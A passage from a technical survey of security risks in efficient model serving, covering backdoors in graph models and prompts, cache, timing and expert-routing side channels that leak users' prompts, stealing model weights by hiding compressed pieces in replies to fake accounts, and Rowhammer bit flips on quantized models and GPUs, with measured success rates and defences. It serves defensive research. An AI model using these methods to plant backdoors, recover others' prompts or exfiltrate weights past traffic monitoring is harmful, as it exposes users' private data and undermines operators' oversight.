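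Attacks on the frozen model's predictions and embeddings worked about as well when Zhu and colleagues adapted it without a prompt, so using a prompt did not clearly make the model itself leak more. Most of the leakage seems to come from how graph networks combine information, whichever method is used to adapt them.

The attacker in these tests had a large advantage, however, because it could train on other nodes from the same graph whose attributes and links it already knew. Since the test nodes came from outside the fifth of the graph set aside for training the target model, the results show what outputs reveal about the nodes a model processes, not what a prompt memorized. Zhu and colleagues did not test membership inference. Adding random noise to the embeddings weakened their attacks but also made the model less accurate, especially on Cora.

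### Backdoors that carry over to new tasks

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a graph model before publishing it usually doesn't know what others will use the model for. A backdoor tied to the label "low risk" would be useless if someone adapted the model to sort research papers. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduces CrossBA, an attack that avoids this problem by tying the trigger to an embedding instead of a label. The trigger is a group of three linked nodes that the attacker attaches to the input. All inputs with the trigger get nearly the same embedding, so any classifier a user later builds will tend to put them in the same class.

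They tested three prompt methods and five graph datasets. The new task differed from pretraining in one of five ways: the kind of task, the subject area, the dataset, the classes or the distribution of the data. The attack success rate was above 85% throughout, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by less than six percentage points. In one test, they pretrained the model on a network of products that people buy together and then adapted it to classify research papers, and the trigger still worked at least 99% of the time.

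A user can try to remove triggers by deleting links between nodes with very different features, but CrossBA's success rate stayed above 70% under this defense because its trigger nodes resemble normal ones.

CrossBA's main weakness is that the attacker can't choose which class the trigger produces. A fraudster who wants a "low risk" rating might find that the trigger makes every account "high risk". *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by preparing triggers for several different embeddings. The attacker makes a few trial queries to find a trigger that produces the label they want. Across three graph foundation models and five datasets, triggered nodes received the chosen label 78.5% to 100% of the time. The rate for CrossBA was 8% to 33%, as expected for an attack that always produces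 a single class the attacker didn't choose.

After Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained part of two of the models, those models still assigned triggered nodes to one fixed class 96% to 99% of the time.

Their method leaves the pretrained model's weights unchanged and searches for triggers that exploit existing weaknesses, which makes it closer to an adversarial example than to a usual backdoor. Downloading a model from an honest publisher may therefore be no protection, since an attacker could probably find triggers for that model too. Limiting who can add nodes and see the resulting predictions would help.

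The prompt can also be the source of a backdoor. Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, left a trusted model, GraphCLIP, unchanged and published a malicious prompt for it. GraphCLIP works on graphs whose nodes contain text, and the trigger combines a small change to a node's wording with a few extra linked nodes. With five training examples per class, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time on two citation networks, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by about two percentage points.

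Retraining the prompt on ten clean examples per class lowered the attack's success rate on Cora from 92.9% to 55.7%, which is still too high. The same retraining cut the success rates of three older attacks to 17% or less. A user with a few labelled examples would do better to train a new prompt, which takes little computation and avoids using a stranger's file.

Training a graph prompt works only if the examples are clean. In *Krait* (Song, Singh and Palanisamy, 2024), the attacker poisons the data used to train the prompt and disguises the trigger as a normal graph prompt. Poisoning 0.15% to 2% of the training nodes was enough for high success rates, and in one case poisoning two nodes was enough for 100%. Existing defences did not reliably detect the attack.

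### Compressed graph models

None of these graph studies compares a full-precision model with a compressed copy, so they offer no direct evidence on how quantization or distillation changes the risks. The same goes for condensation, which replaces a large training graph with a small synthetic one. The studies also rely on public graphs, such as those of papers, products and molecules. The largest graph in *GraphTheft* has 169,343 nodes, and none is a payment network.

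The similarity attack needs only the model's predictions, so it should infer links about as well after compression that barely changes them. For example, if rounding moved account A's low-risk probability from 0.80 to 0.79 and B's from 0.75 to 0.76, the two would still look linked. A distilled student learns to match its teacher's predictions, so it would probably reproduce the same similarities. Rounding also seems unlikely to remove a trigger that moves an embedding a long way, since backdoors in image classifiers survived it.

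The effect of condensation is harder to predict. The synthetic nodes don't correspond to real accounts, but the developer computes them from real accounts, so they could retain information about unusual customers.

A bank that compresses its graph model should therefore test both the original and the compressed copy on the same accounts. When testing whether an attacker can infer links, it should include pairs of similar accounts with no payments between them, because an attacker is most likely to mistake these for linked pairs.

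## What fast and shared serving reveals about users' prompts

The prompts people send to a model are often as private as the records used to train it. A patient may describe symptoms to a medical chatbot, or a company may paste in a contract. These prompts can leak from the service that runs the model, even if no one can learn anything about the training data from the weights. Operators use shortcuts to answer many people quickly on the same machines, and these shortcuts make the timing or size of a reply depend on the text.

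The risk of timing attacks comes from techniques that do less work on some texts than on others. Quantization and distillation save about the same amount of work on every prompt, and *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) lists both as safe from these attacks.

### Why a repeated opening gets a faster reply

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, called the key and the value, which it uses to take that token into account when processing later ones. The key-value cache stores these lists so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token of its reply.

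A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. When two prompts start with the same tokens, a server can therefore compute the keys and values for those tokens once and use them for both. The match must be exact from the first token. After processing "Summarize our contract with Acme", a server can reuse most of that work for "Summarize our contract with Apex" but none of it for "Please summarize our contract with Acme".

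Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on an Nvidia A100 and found that the first token of a reply took about 22% as long when the prompt was already in the cache. If all customers share one cache, an unusually fast first token suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Network delays and server load blur the difference. Suppose the first token takes 300 milliseconds on average when the opening is in the cache and 360 when it isn't, and that both times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60. An attacker who treats anything under 330 milliseconds as a match will often be wrong after one measurement. Averaging $n$ independent measurements reduces the standard deviation to $60/\sqrt{n}$, which pulls the two curves apart:

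| Measurements averaged | Standard deviation (ms) | Wrong verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 31 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 |
| 16 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.6 |

Real servers show the same effect. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) trained a classifier to tell matches from non-matches on an unprotected server. Its AUC was 0.807 with 10 measurements per guess and 0.962 with 20.

Independent measurements are hard to get, however. The attacker's first attempt puts the text it sends in the cache, so a second attempt will be fast whether or not anyone else sent that text. The attacker has to wait for the entry to expire or push it out with other requests, and then the victim has to send the prompt again.

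### Audits of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 of the second account's response times with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if the chance of seeing a difference that large without caching was below about one in 100 million.

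Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate, unrelated customers shared a cache. For OpenAI, this applied to a model that turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and both companies' documentation said so. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its model before the study came out.

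A timing test can miss caching. DeepSeek reported how many tokens it had taken from its cache, so Gu and colleagues knew it was caching their prompts, but they found no significant difference in response times.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) later found that a middleman can undo a provider's protection. It tested OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers access to many providers through one account. By default, OpenRouter sends customers' requests using its own credentials, so a provider that keeps a separate cache for each organisation treats all those customers as one organisation. Fahey tested one model from each of three providers in November and December 2025. The table shows whether one account's prompts could match another's cached prompts.

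| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Every reported count showed reuse | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | First token in 386 ms, compared with 428 | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of requests showed reuse | No sharing found |

Fahey concludes that all three providers' caches leaked through OpenRouter, but the evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Under the study's own rule, reported counts proved sharing only if more than half of the requests showed reuse. Still, the prompts were random letters, so even a few matches between accounts suggest that the accounts were not fully separated.

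The timing difference on Groq was too small to meet Fahey's threshold, so the Groq result came from a response field that gives the number of cached tokens. An operator who hides timing differences should also keep this field from revealing matches with other customers' prompts.

Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond when Fahey invited its team to the repository. Fahey reports no fix. Customers can protect themselves by giving OpenRouter their own provider credentials or calling the provider directly.

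### What an attacker must already know

An attacker can use a shared cache to check their own guess at a victim's prompt. The guess must match the prompt from the first token, and the matching part must be long enough to save a noticeable amount of time. Gu and colleagues' tests worked well on prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but their accuracy fell to chance as prompts became very short. The attacker must also test the guess before the cached data expires. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists cache lifetimes of five minutes for Anthropic, five to ten minutes for OpenAI, and hours to days for DeepSeek.

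In principle, an attacker could reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time by trying every possible next token and keeping the one that gives a fast reply. Fahey warns of this attack and cites Gu and colleagues, who described it but could not make it work. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single mistake ruins every later guess.

Attacks in more controlled settings have succeeded more often. Chu and colleagues cite earlier studies with success rates of 89% to 99%, in which the attacks needed roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Gu and colleagues doubt that one of these attacks, EarlyBird, is a realistic threat, because its test ran without network delays, relied on knowing what kinds of prompts to expect, and cleared the cache between measurements.

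The danger is greatest when the attacker knows everything in the prompt except a few details. In one of Yan and Zhang's tests, the attacker knew a medical template and had lists of 500 names and 500 conditions. Without a defence, the attack recovered both the name and the condition in 59.4% of cases from a model with 14 billion weights and 34.2% from one with 8 billion, but never from one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a match saves more time.

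Some services also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer to any question similar enough to an earlier one. In 96% to 99% of attempts, Yan and Zhang's attacker correctly identified which of ten medical topics another user had asked about.

### What the rhythm of a reply reveals

In other attacks, the attacker watches the victim's network traffic, for example as an internet provider or through a compromised router, and needs no shared cache. Most chat services send a reply in pieces as the model generates it, and encryption hides the words but not the time or size of each packet.

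Speculative decoding makes those pieces more revealing. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it disagrees with and supplies its own token there. If it accepts the whole draft, it can add one more. If it accepts each drafted token with probability $a$, independently of the others, a draft of $k$ tokens yields on average

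$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens per round. With four drafted tokens, this is about 4.1 when $a$ is 0.9 and 1.9 when $a$ is 0.5. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger groups or with shorter gaps than surprising text, so different replies can have recognisably different rhythms.

Carlini and Nasr recorded only packet times when they tested five speed-up methods on open models. After a conversation with eight follow-up messages, they could tell medical questions from programming questions 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method. On the ChatGPT website, where they also used packet sizes, they told the two topics apart from a single message with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. With ten possible languages, they identified the language of a reply about 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

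These attacks need training examples from the same service, which can go out of date. The accuracy of a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's timing suddenly dropped to chance after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Accuracy on Claude 3 stayed high throughout.

An attacker who can add text to a user's prompt can learn more. Carlini and Nasr describe a company whose research tool sends a user's private text to a model along with the company's own questions. The company can't see the replies but can time them. In their test, the prompt contained a secret number, and the added question was whether its first digit was, for example, 7. They searched for a wording to which the small model always answered "no" while the large model usually answered correctly. When the digit was 7, the large model rejected the small model's draft, which delayed the second token. With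 the best wording, the timing correctly showed whether the guessed digit was right 97.2% of the time.

Packet size can be a clearer signal than timing. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. They tested four kinds of speculative decoding at four temperatures, and the table gives results for the lowest and the highest. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

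| Method | Where the draft comes from | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 (%) | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier text | 100 | 99.6 |
| BiLD | A small model | 95.2 | 63.6 |
| LADE | Phrases the large model produced earlier | 91.6 | 61.2 |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal values | 77.6 | 24.0 |

The EAGLE test used a server more than 1,500 miles away. With packet times instead of sizes, accuracy at temperature 0.3 was only 14.4%, and it fell to 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server.

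The attack was much easier when the attacker knew the questions' exact wording. When users reworded the questions, accuracy was at most 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE. An eavesdropper on a general-purpose chatbot would have to consider far more than 50 possible questions, so these results apply mainly to services that answer a limited range of questions.

REST can also leak the text in its store. Whenever several tokens arrive together, a customer can tell that the store contains that phrase. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations by prompting the model to extend phrases they had already found. They recommend filling such stores only with public or anonymised text.

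Turning off speculative decoding would still leave some revealing patterns in network traffic. The attack in *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers a prompt's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, even when a provider groups several tokens together.

### Which parts of the model a token uses

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only part of its weights for each token. Many of its layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them to process each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses six per token. The router's choice depends on the text, so anyone who learns which experts ran also learns something about the text.

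Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, picks four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so a token's choices can carry at most

$$24 \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits}.$$

Identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes less than 18 bits. The expert choices in different layers overlap heavily, but a decoder trained on 100 million tokens still recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from those choices alone.

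That test gave the attacker a complete and accurate record of the choices in every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another, or systematically test longer passages. A company could expose such a record by spreading a model over machines it doesn't control or by keeping the record in ordinary logs. Nuriyev and Kulp advise protecting it as carefully as the text itself.

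An outsider would have to infer from the hardware which experts the model uses. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a program running on the same machine as the model. The model processes a prompt's tokens together, so the program could measure only how much work each expert did on the prompt. But the model writes its reply one token at a time, so the program could identify the experts used for each token of the reply. The attack inferred private details in healthcare prompts 99.8% of the time and reconstructed replies with 92.8% success. However, the attacker had to share a processor core with the victim or have access to the graphics processor's performance counters, which an ordinary customer of a chat service does not have.

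Some of these models can also leak one user's text through another user's reply. Servers process many prompts together in a batch. In an ordinary model, the prompts in a batch don't affect each other. In a design called expert-choice routing, however, each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the entire batch, up to a limit of

$$K = \frac{\gamma B L}{N},$$

where $B$ is the number of texts, $L$ is their length in tokens, $N$ is the number of experts and $\gamma$ adjusts the capacity. An expert skips the remaining tokens, so one user's text can push out part of another's.

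*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can use this competition to recover secret messages. The attacker fills all but one place in an expert's list, then submits a guess for the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens have equal scores, and their order in the batch decides which gets the last place. Reversing the order then changes the attacker's own output. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using about 100 queries per letter.

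The test was heavily simplified, using only the first two layers of Mixtral, 27 possible characters, and some internal values rounded so that ties would occur. The attacker had a copy of the model and could repeatedly place their own text in the same batch as the victim's. For a model with $D$ layers of $N$ experts each, the general attack may have to check $2^{DN}$ combinations of experts, which is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts but $2^{256}$ for Mixtral's 32 layers. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems for now. Operators can prevent it by choosing a routing method that keeps different users' data independent, and randomizing the batch order should also disrupt it.

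### Protecting a shared cache

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user's requests from matching another's, but the server must repeat work whenever different users send the same opening. The amount of repeated work depends on the service. Gu and colleagues expected it to be small, because strangers rarely send the same long text. In one chat dataset that Chu and colleagues examined, servers could reuse 9.45% of the work between users and 31.47% within each user's own conversations. In a set of prompts for many tasks, they could reuse 63.10% between users and none within a single user's prompts. Separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

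Addagada proposes separating users only from the point where their prompts begin to differ, so that they can still share a common template. Based on a simulation, this would keep an estimated 93% of the cache's benefit. The method depends on correctly identifying where the private text starts.

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV shares only text that seems harmless. It treats everything as private at first, then checks it for personal information in the background and releases what passes. Compared with separate caches, it reduced the extra delay by up to 40.58% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests. But any private text it mistakes for harmless becomes available for matching. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) also isolates prompts selectively.

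Yan and Zhang's Mirage looks for guessing instead. An attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening, so Mirage counts how many each user tries after a sensitive opening. It answers the first at normal speed. If the user quickly tries another, Mirage delays the reply until it looks as slow as one that didn't match. The graphics processor keeps working at full speed during the delay. The table compares how the defences performed against EarlyBird. In this test, EarlyBird tried to find one token from a list of 467 on a model with 14 billion weights. The last column covers public prompts.

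| Defence | Attack success (%) | Extra delay before the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | None |
| Separate cache for each user | 0.5 | About 45% |
| SafeKV | 0.5 | Almost none |
| Mirage | 0.2 | At most 1.5% |

Under heavy load, a server with an 8-billion-weight model handled about 1.6 times as many requests with Mirage as with separate caches.

These figures come from Mirage's designers, and some users wait longer than the low average delay suggests. On the same 8-billion-weight model, a reply to a sensitive prompt normally started after 150 milliseconds, but after 418 milliseconds once Mirage suspected an attack. Under Mirage's default rule, a doctor who quickly asked two different questions about one patient's record would also get the slower reply. For a small service, or one whose users rarely send the same text, separate caches are simpler and don't depend on recognising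 sensitive text or suspicious behaviour.

### Hiding the pattern of a reply

None of these cache defences hides packet sizes from someone watching the network. Wei and colleagues tested ways to do that at temperature 0.8, with these results for the attack on 50 known questions:

| Defence | Accuracy on REST (%) | Accuracy on LADE (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 65 | None |
| Sending text once every 20 rounds | 52 | 9.2 | Long pauses between pieces of text |
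| Adding up to 48 random bytes per packet | 27 | About 2 | 5 to 9 times as much data |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | 2 | 2 | 230 times as much data |

Full padding adds little data overall because the text in each packet is tiny. A fully padded reply sent in 500 packets would come to about half a megabyte. Combining text affects the user more because words appear less often. If each round took 50 milliseconds and each packet combined 20 rounds, new words would appear only once a second.

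Constant padding hides message sizes but not timing. To hide timing, Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. An interval of 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50% to 300%. At 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic falls below 10% and each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds later. To hide both size and timing, the operator would also have to make every message the same size.

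Users who can't change how a service sends its replies may be able to request the whole reply at once. This hides the timing between parts of the reply but still reveals its approximate length and how long it took.

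## Keeping the weights from theft and corruption

An operator has to protect the model's weights as well as its users' prompts. A thief who takes the weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation built from its answers. An attacker who can change the weights in memory can ruin a model that passed every check at download. Compression makes theft easier because there is less data to copy. Its effect on corruption is mixed, since rounded weights tolerate errors well but the unrounded numbers stored beside them do not.

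### How small a stolen model can be

A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which would take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. At 1 bit each they take up 125 gigabytes and the transfer takes less than three hours, so the owner has much less time to notice a theft.

Rounding a finished model that coarsely normally ruins it, but a thief can expand the stolen weights back to full size and retrain the model to repair the damage. The thief needs to do this only once. An ordinary user doesn't have this option, because they compress a model to make it cheaper to run and need the compressed weights to work as they are.

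Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how far this can go in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a shared list, so it mostly stores positions in that list. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After expanding the weights, they retrained Qwen2-1.5B on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data, and Qwen2-7B on 50 million. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%. AQLM is a quantization method for models that must run in compressed form.

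| Model | Bits per weight | Expanded and retrained (%) | AQLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original 56.5%) | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original 70.5%) | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

Compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight made it 14 times smaller and lowered its score by only 1.6 points. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, so the knowledge came from the stolen weights. Retraining did not fully restore the model, though, as its perplexity on web text was about 40, compared with 27 for the original. The larger model lost five points even at 3 bits, perhaps because it was retrained much less.

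Brown and colleagues say that attackers could compress models 16 to 100 times with little loss, a stronger claim than these results support. For their most striking figure, 160 times for Llama-3-70B, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test whether the model still worked. Kaya's experiments with rounding showed that errors of the same size can affect a model very differently, so a close match between weights is weak evidence of quality.

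### How long the theft would take

In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot carry out a disk. The provider inspects outgoing traffic to make sure it looks like normal replies. The attacker therefore opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the model in the replies to them. The number of days this takes is

$$T = \frac{Mc}{ENs},$$

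where $M$ is the model's size in bits, $c$ is the fraction left after compression, $E$ is the number of bits each account receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts and $s$ is the share of those bits that can hold hidden data. If the provider has a probability $p$ of detecting the theft each day, the attacker finishes undetected with probability $(1-p)^T$.

They consider a model with 1.8 trillion weights, up to 200,000 fake accounts, one hidden bit in every ten and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. With those figures and compression to half a bit per weight, the formula gives these results:

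| Each account's daily use | Time, uncompressed | Time, compressed 32 times | Chance of success, uncompressed → compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% → 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% → 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | 99.4% → over 99.9% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% for both |

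Compression increases the risk of theft most for a service that sends only text, because an attacker could steal even an uncompressed model within hours from a service that sends a lot of video.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. With 2,000 fake accounts instead of 200,000, the text-only theft would take 51 years even after compression. Raising the daily chance of detection from 0.1% to 1% would cut the chance that a 188-day theft succeeds from 83% to 15%. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1% without measurements, because they expect a careful attacker to keep the risk low. They also assume that the chance of detection doesn't depend on how much data the attacker sends, and they leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the server, which could raise an alarm.

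### Limits on outgoing data and access

The 100 megabits per second in the opening example is about 1,800 times the rate in the text-only scenario. A provider that doesn't restrict outgoing data gives up most of the advantage of that lower rate. Brown and colleagues recommend capping uploads at what real users need. They also suggest producing images and speech on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text.

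Changing the weights helped less. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another defence regularly transforms some of the weights without changing the model's output, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this by converting the pieces to a standard form. In a test on one layer, Brown and colleagues recovered working weights after a few dozen training steps, although recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

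Upload caps also don't stop every kind of attack. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises a report by the research organisation RAND that identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights, including using stolen credentials.

According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its stolen internal credentials. At first, it found no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, intruders used a security incident at one of its cloud suppliers to enter its development machines. Fireworks confirmed on 10 November that they had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. It has since replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and isolated the affected systems. The attack appears to be linked to a criminal trade in stolen access to language models, so the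 weights may not have been the main target.

A leak can also start with someone who has legitimate access. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that an employee of an early-access customer leaked a quantized Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024. An upload cap on Mistral's own servers would not have stopped this. Attackers and insiders have both obtained weights in practice, but neither report describes anyone hiding compressed weights in a model's replies.

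### Watermarks and fingerprints after compression

The leaked Mistral model contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a copy. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records when and where the owner deployed a copy by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in a layer. Adding it takes a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message.

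The watermark was not tested after compression or against deliberate removal. In the theft scenario it is meant to trace, the thief would compress the weights to about 1 bit each and might retrain the model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. It is therefore unknown whether the watermark would survive such a theft.

An owner needs the suspect model's weights to read this kind of watermark, but can check a fingerprint with queries alone, because the fingerprinted model was trained to give distinctive answers to secret questions. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests a fingerprint called CH, which uses ten questions and treats two matching answers as proof. The table gives the share of questions that still produced the planned answer in three tests.

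| Compression | Planned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 60, 90, 60 |
| Wanda or SparseGPT, 20% of weights removed | 90, 100, 100 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 50, 80, 90 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 60, 90, 100 |

Every compressed copy passed easily. Even if each question independently had a 50% chance of producing a match, ten questions would produce fewer than two matches only about 1% of the time.

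Other fingerprint designs give similar results, though their own designers ran the tests. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its fingerprint still worked after quantization, and that most models kept it after fine-tuning on ordinary data. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that its fingerprint survived quantization, pruning and fine-tuning, while some earlier ones failed. Fingerprints therefore seem to survive the compression an ordinary user would apply, though a thief's more extreme compression and retraining would be a harder test.

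Distillation is more likely to remove both kinds of mark. A pattern in the teacher's weights has no obvious way to reach the student's. A fingerprint works much like a backdoor triggered by a secret question, so distillation should often remove it, as it should many ordinary backdoors. An owner therefore shouldn't count on either mark to identify a distilled copy.

### What one flipped bit can do

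An attacker can also damage a model without copying it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in closely packed rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows and flip their bits. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Because Rowhammer changes the copy of the model in memory, checking the downloaded file won't reveal the damage.

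The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the computer stores the weight. In a common 16-bit floating-point format, five of the bits are an exponent that sets the number's size. The weight 0.5 has the exponent 01110, or 14, which represents $2^{14-15}$. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes $2^{30-15} = 32{,}768$, which can overwhelm everything else in its layer.

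A bit flip can't change a 4-bit integer weight nearly as much. If the step size is 0.1, the code 0011 means 3 steps, or 0.3. Flipping its first bit gives 1011, which means −5 in the usual signed notation, so the weight becomes −0.5. That change of eight steps, or 0.8, is the largest a single flip can cause.

Experiments on language models mostly fit this pattern. *SBFA* (2025) found 15 bits in a 16-bit Qwen3-4B that could each ruin its MMLU accuracy if flipped, but only three in an 8-bit copy. *TFL* (2026) and *BitHydra* (2025) also describe 8-bit integers as harder to attack than floating-point weights. In *SilentStriker* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school math problems dropped sharply after about 20 flips at 8 bits and 40 in FP4, a 4-bit format. The 8-bit model's replies still read almost as naturally as before, so a user might not notice the damage.

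A quantized model still contains some high-precision numbers. If the step size in the example is a 16-bit floating-point number, flipping its first exponent bit multiplies every weight that uses it by 65,536, so a weight of 0.3 becomes about 19,700. Models also keep higher precision for biases, which are constants added to a layer's results, and for normalization weights, which help keep values in a workable range.

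Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, attacked these biases and normalization weights in six small classifiers and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. The rounded weights hold more than 99.96% of the bits in the 8-bit language models, so random flips nearly always hit them. Up to 64 random flips reduced a language model to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs. When all the flips hit the high-precision biases and normalization weights, up to 64 flips did so in at least 81.5% of runs. Compressing the rest of the model further didn't help, as the attack succeeded in 96% of runs on Llama-3.2-3B at both 6 and 4 bits.

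Those figures assume that the attacker can flip any bit in the target area. Abumandour and colleagues also ran the attack on a real server, where all four language models fell to a median MMLU accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing. The attacker needed to know the model's design but not its weights, and had to run an ordinary program on the same processor while the model loaded. After preparation, the attack took about half a minute. The models were in the server's main memory, not on a graphics card.

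### Bit flips on graphics cards

Most large models run on graphics processors, whose memory seemed harder to attack until recently. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. It produced only eight flips, but a single flip in the exponent of a 16-bit weight cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, with error correction turned off.

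According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, two attacks published in April 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used bit flips on the graphics card to gain control of the whole computer. They worked only if the IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can reach, was off. A third attack published that month worked even with the IOMMU on. An attacker with this much control could copy the weights as well as corrupt them.

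Most graphics cards with GDDR6 memory appear to be vulnerable. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers found bit flips in most of the 25 GDDR6 cards they tested, but none in newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

By August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the 2025 study. It did this by reading the rows next to its target much more often than the decoy rows that divert the chip's built-in protection.

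### What error correction and integrity checks prevent

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that reveal changes. On these cards it can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but it may miss three. That was enough to stop the earlier attacks on graphics cards. GPUThor produces so many flips that several sometimes land in the same block.

With error correction on, Lin, Qu and colleagues caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't detect. Each detected error makes the card unusable until someone resets it, and the researchers caused about one an hour. Programs can also keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after detection, which was long enough to take over the computer when the IOMMU was off. The undetected error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. Preparation took four days, and the final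 step took less than two minutes.

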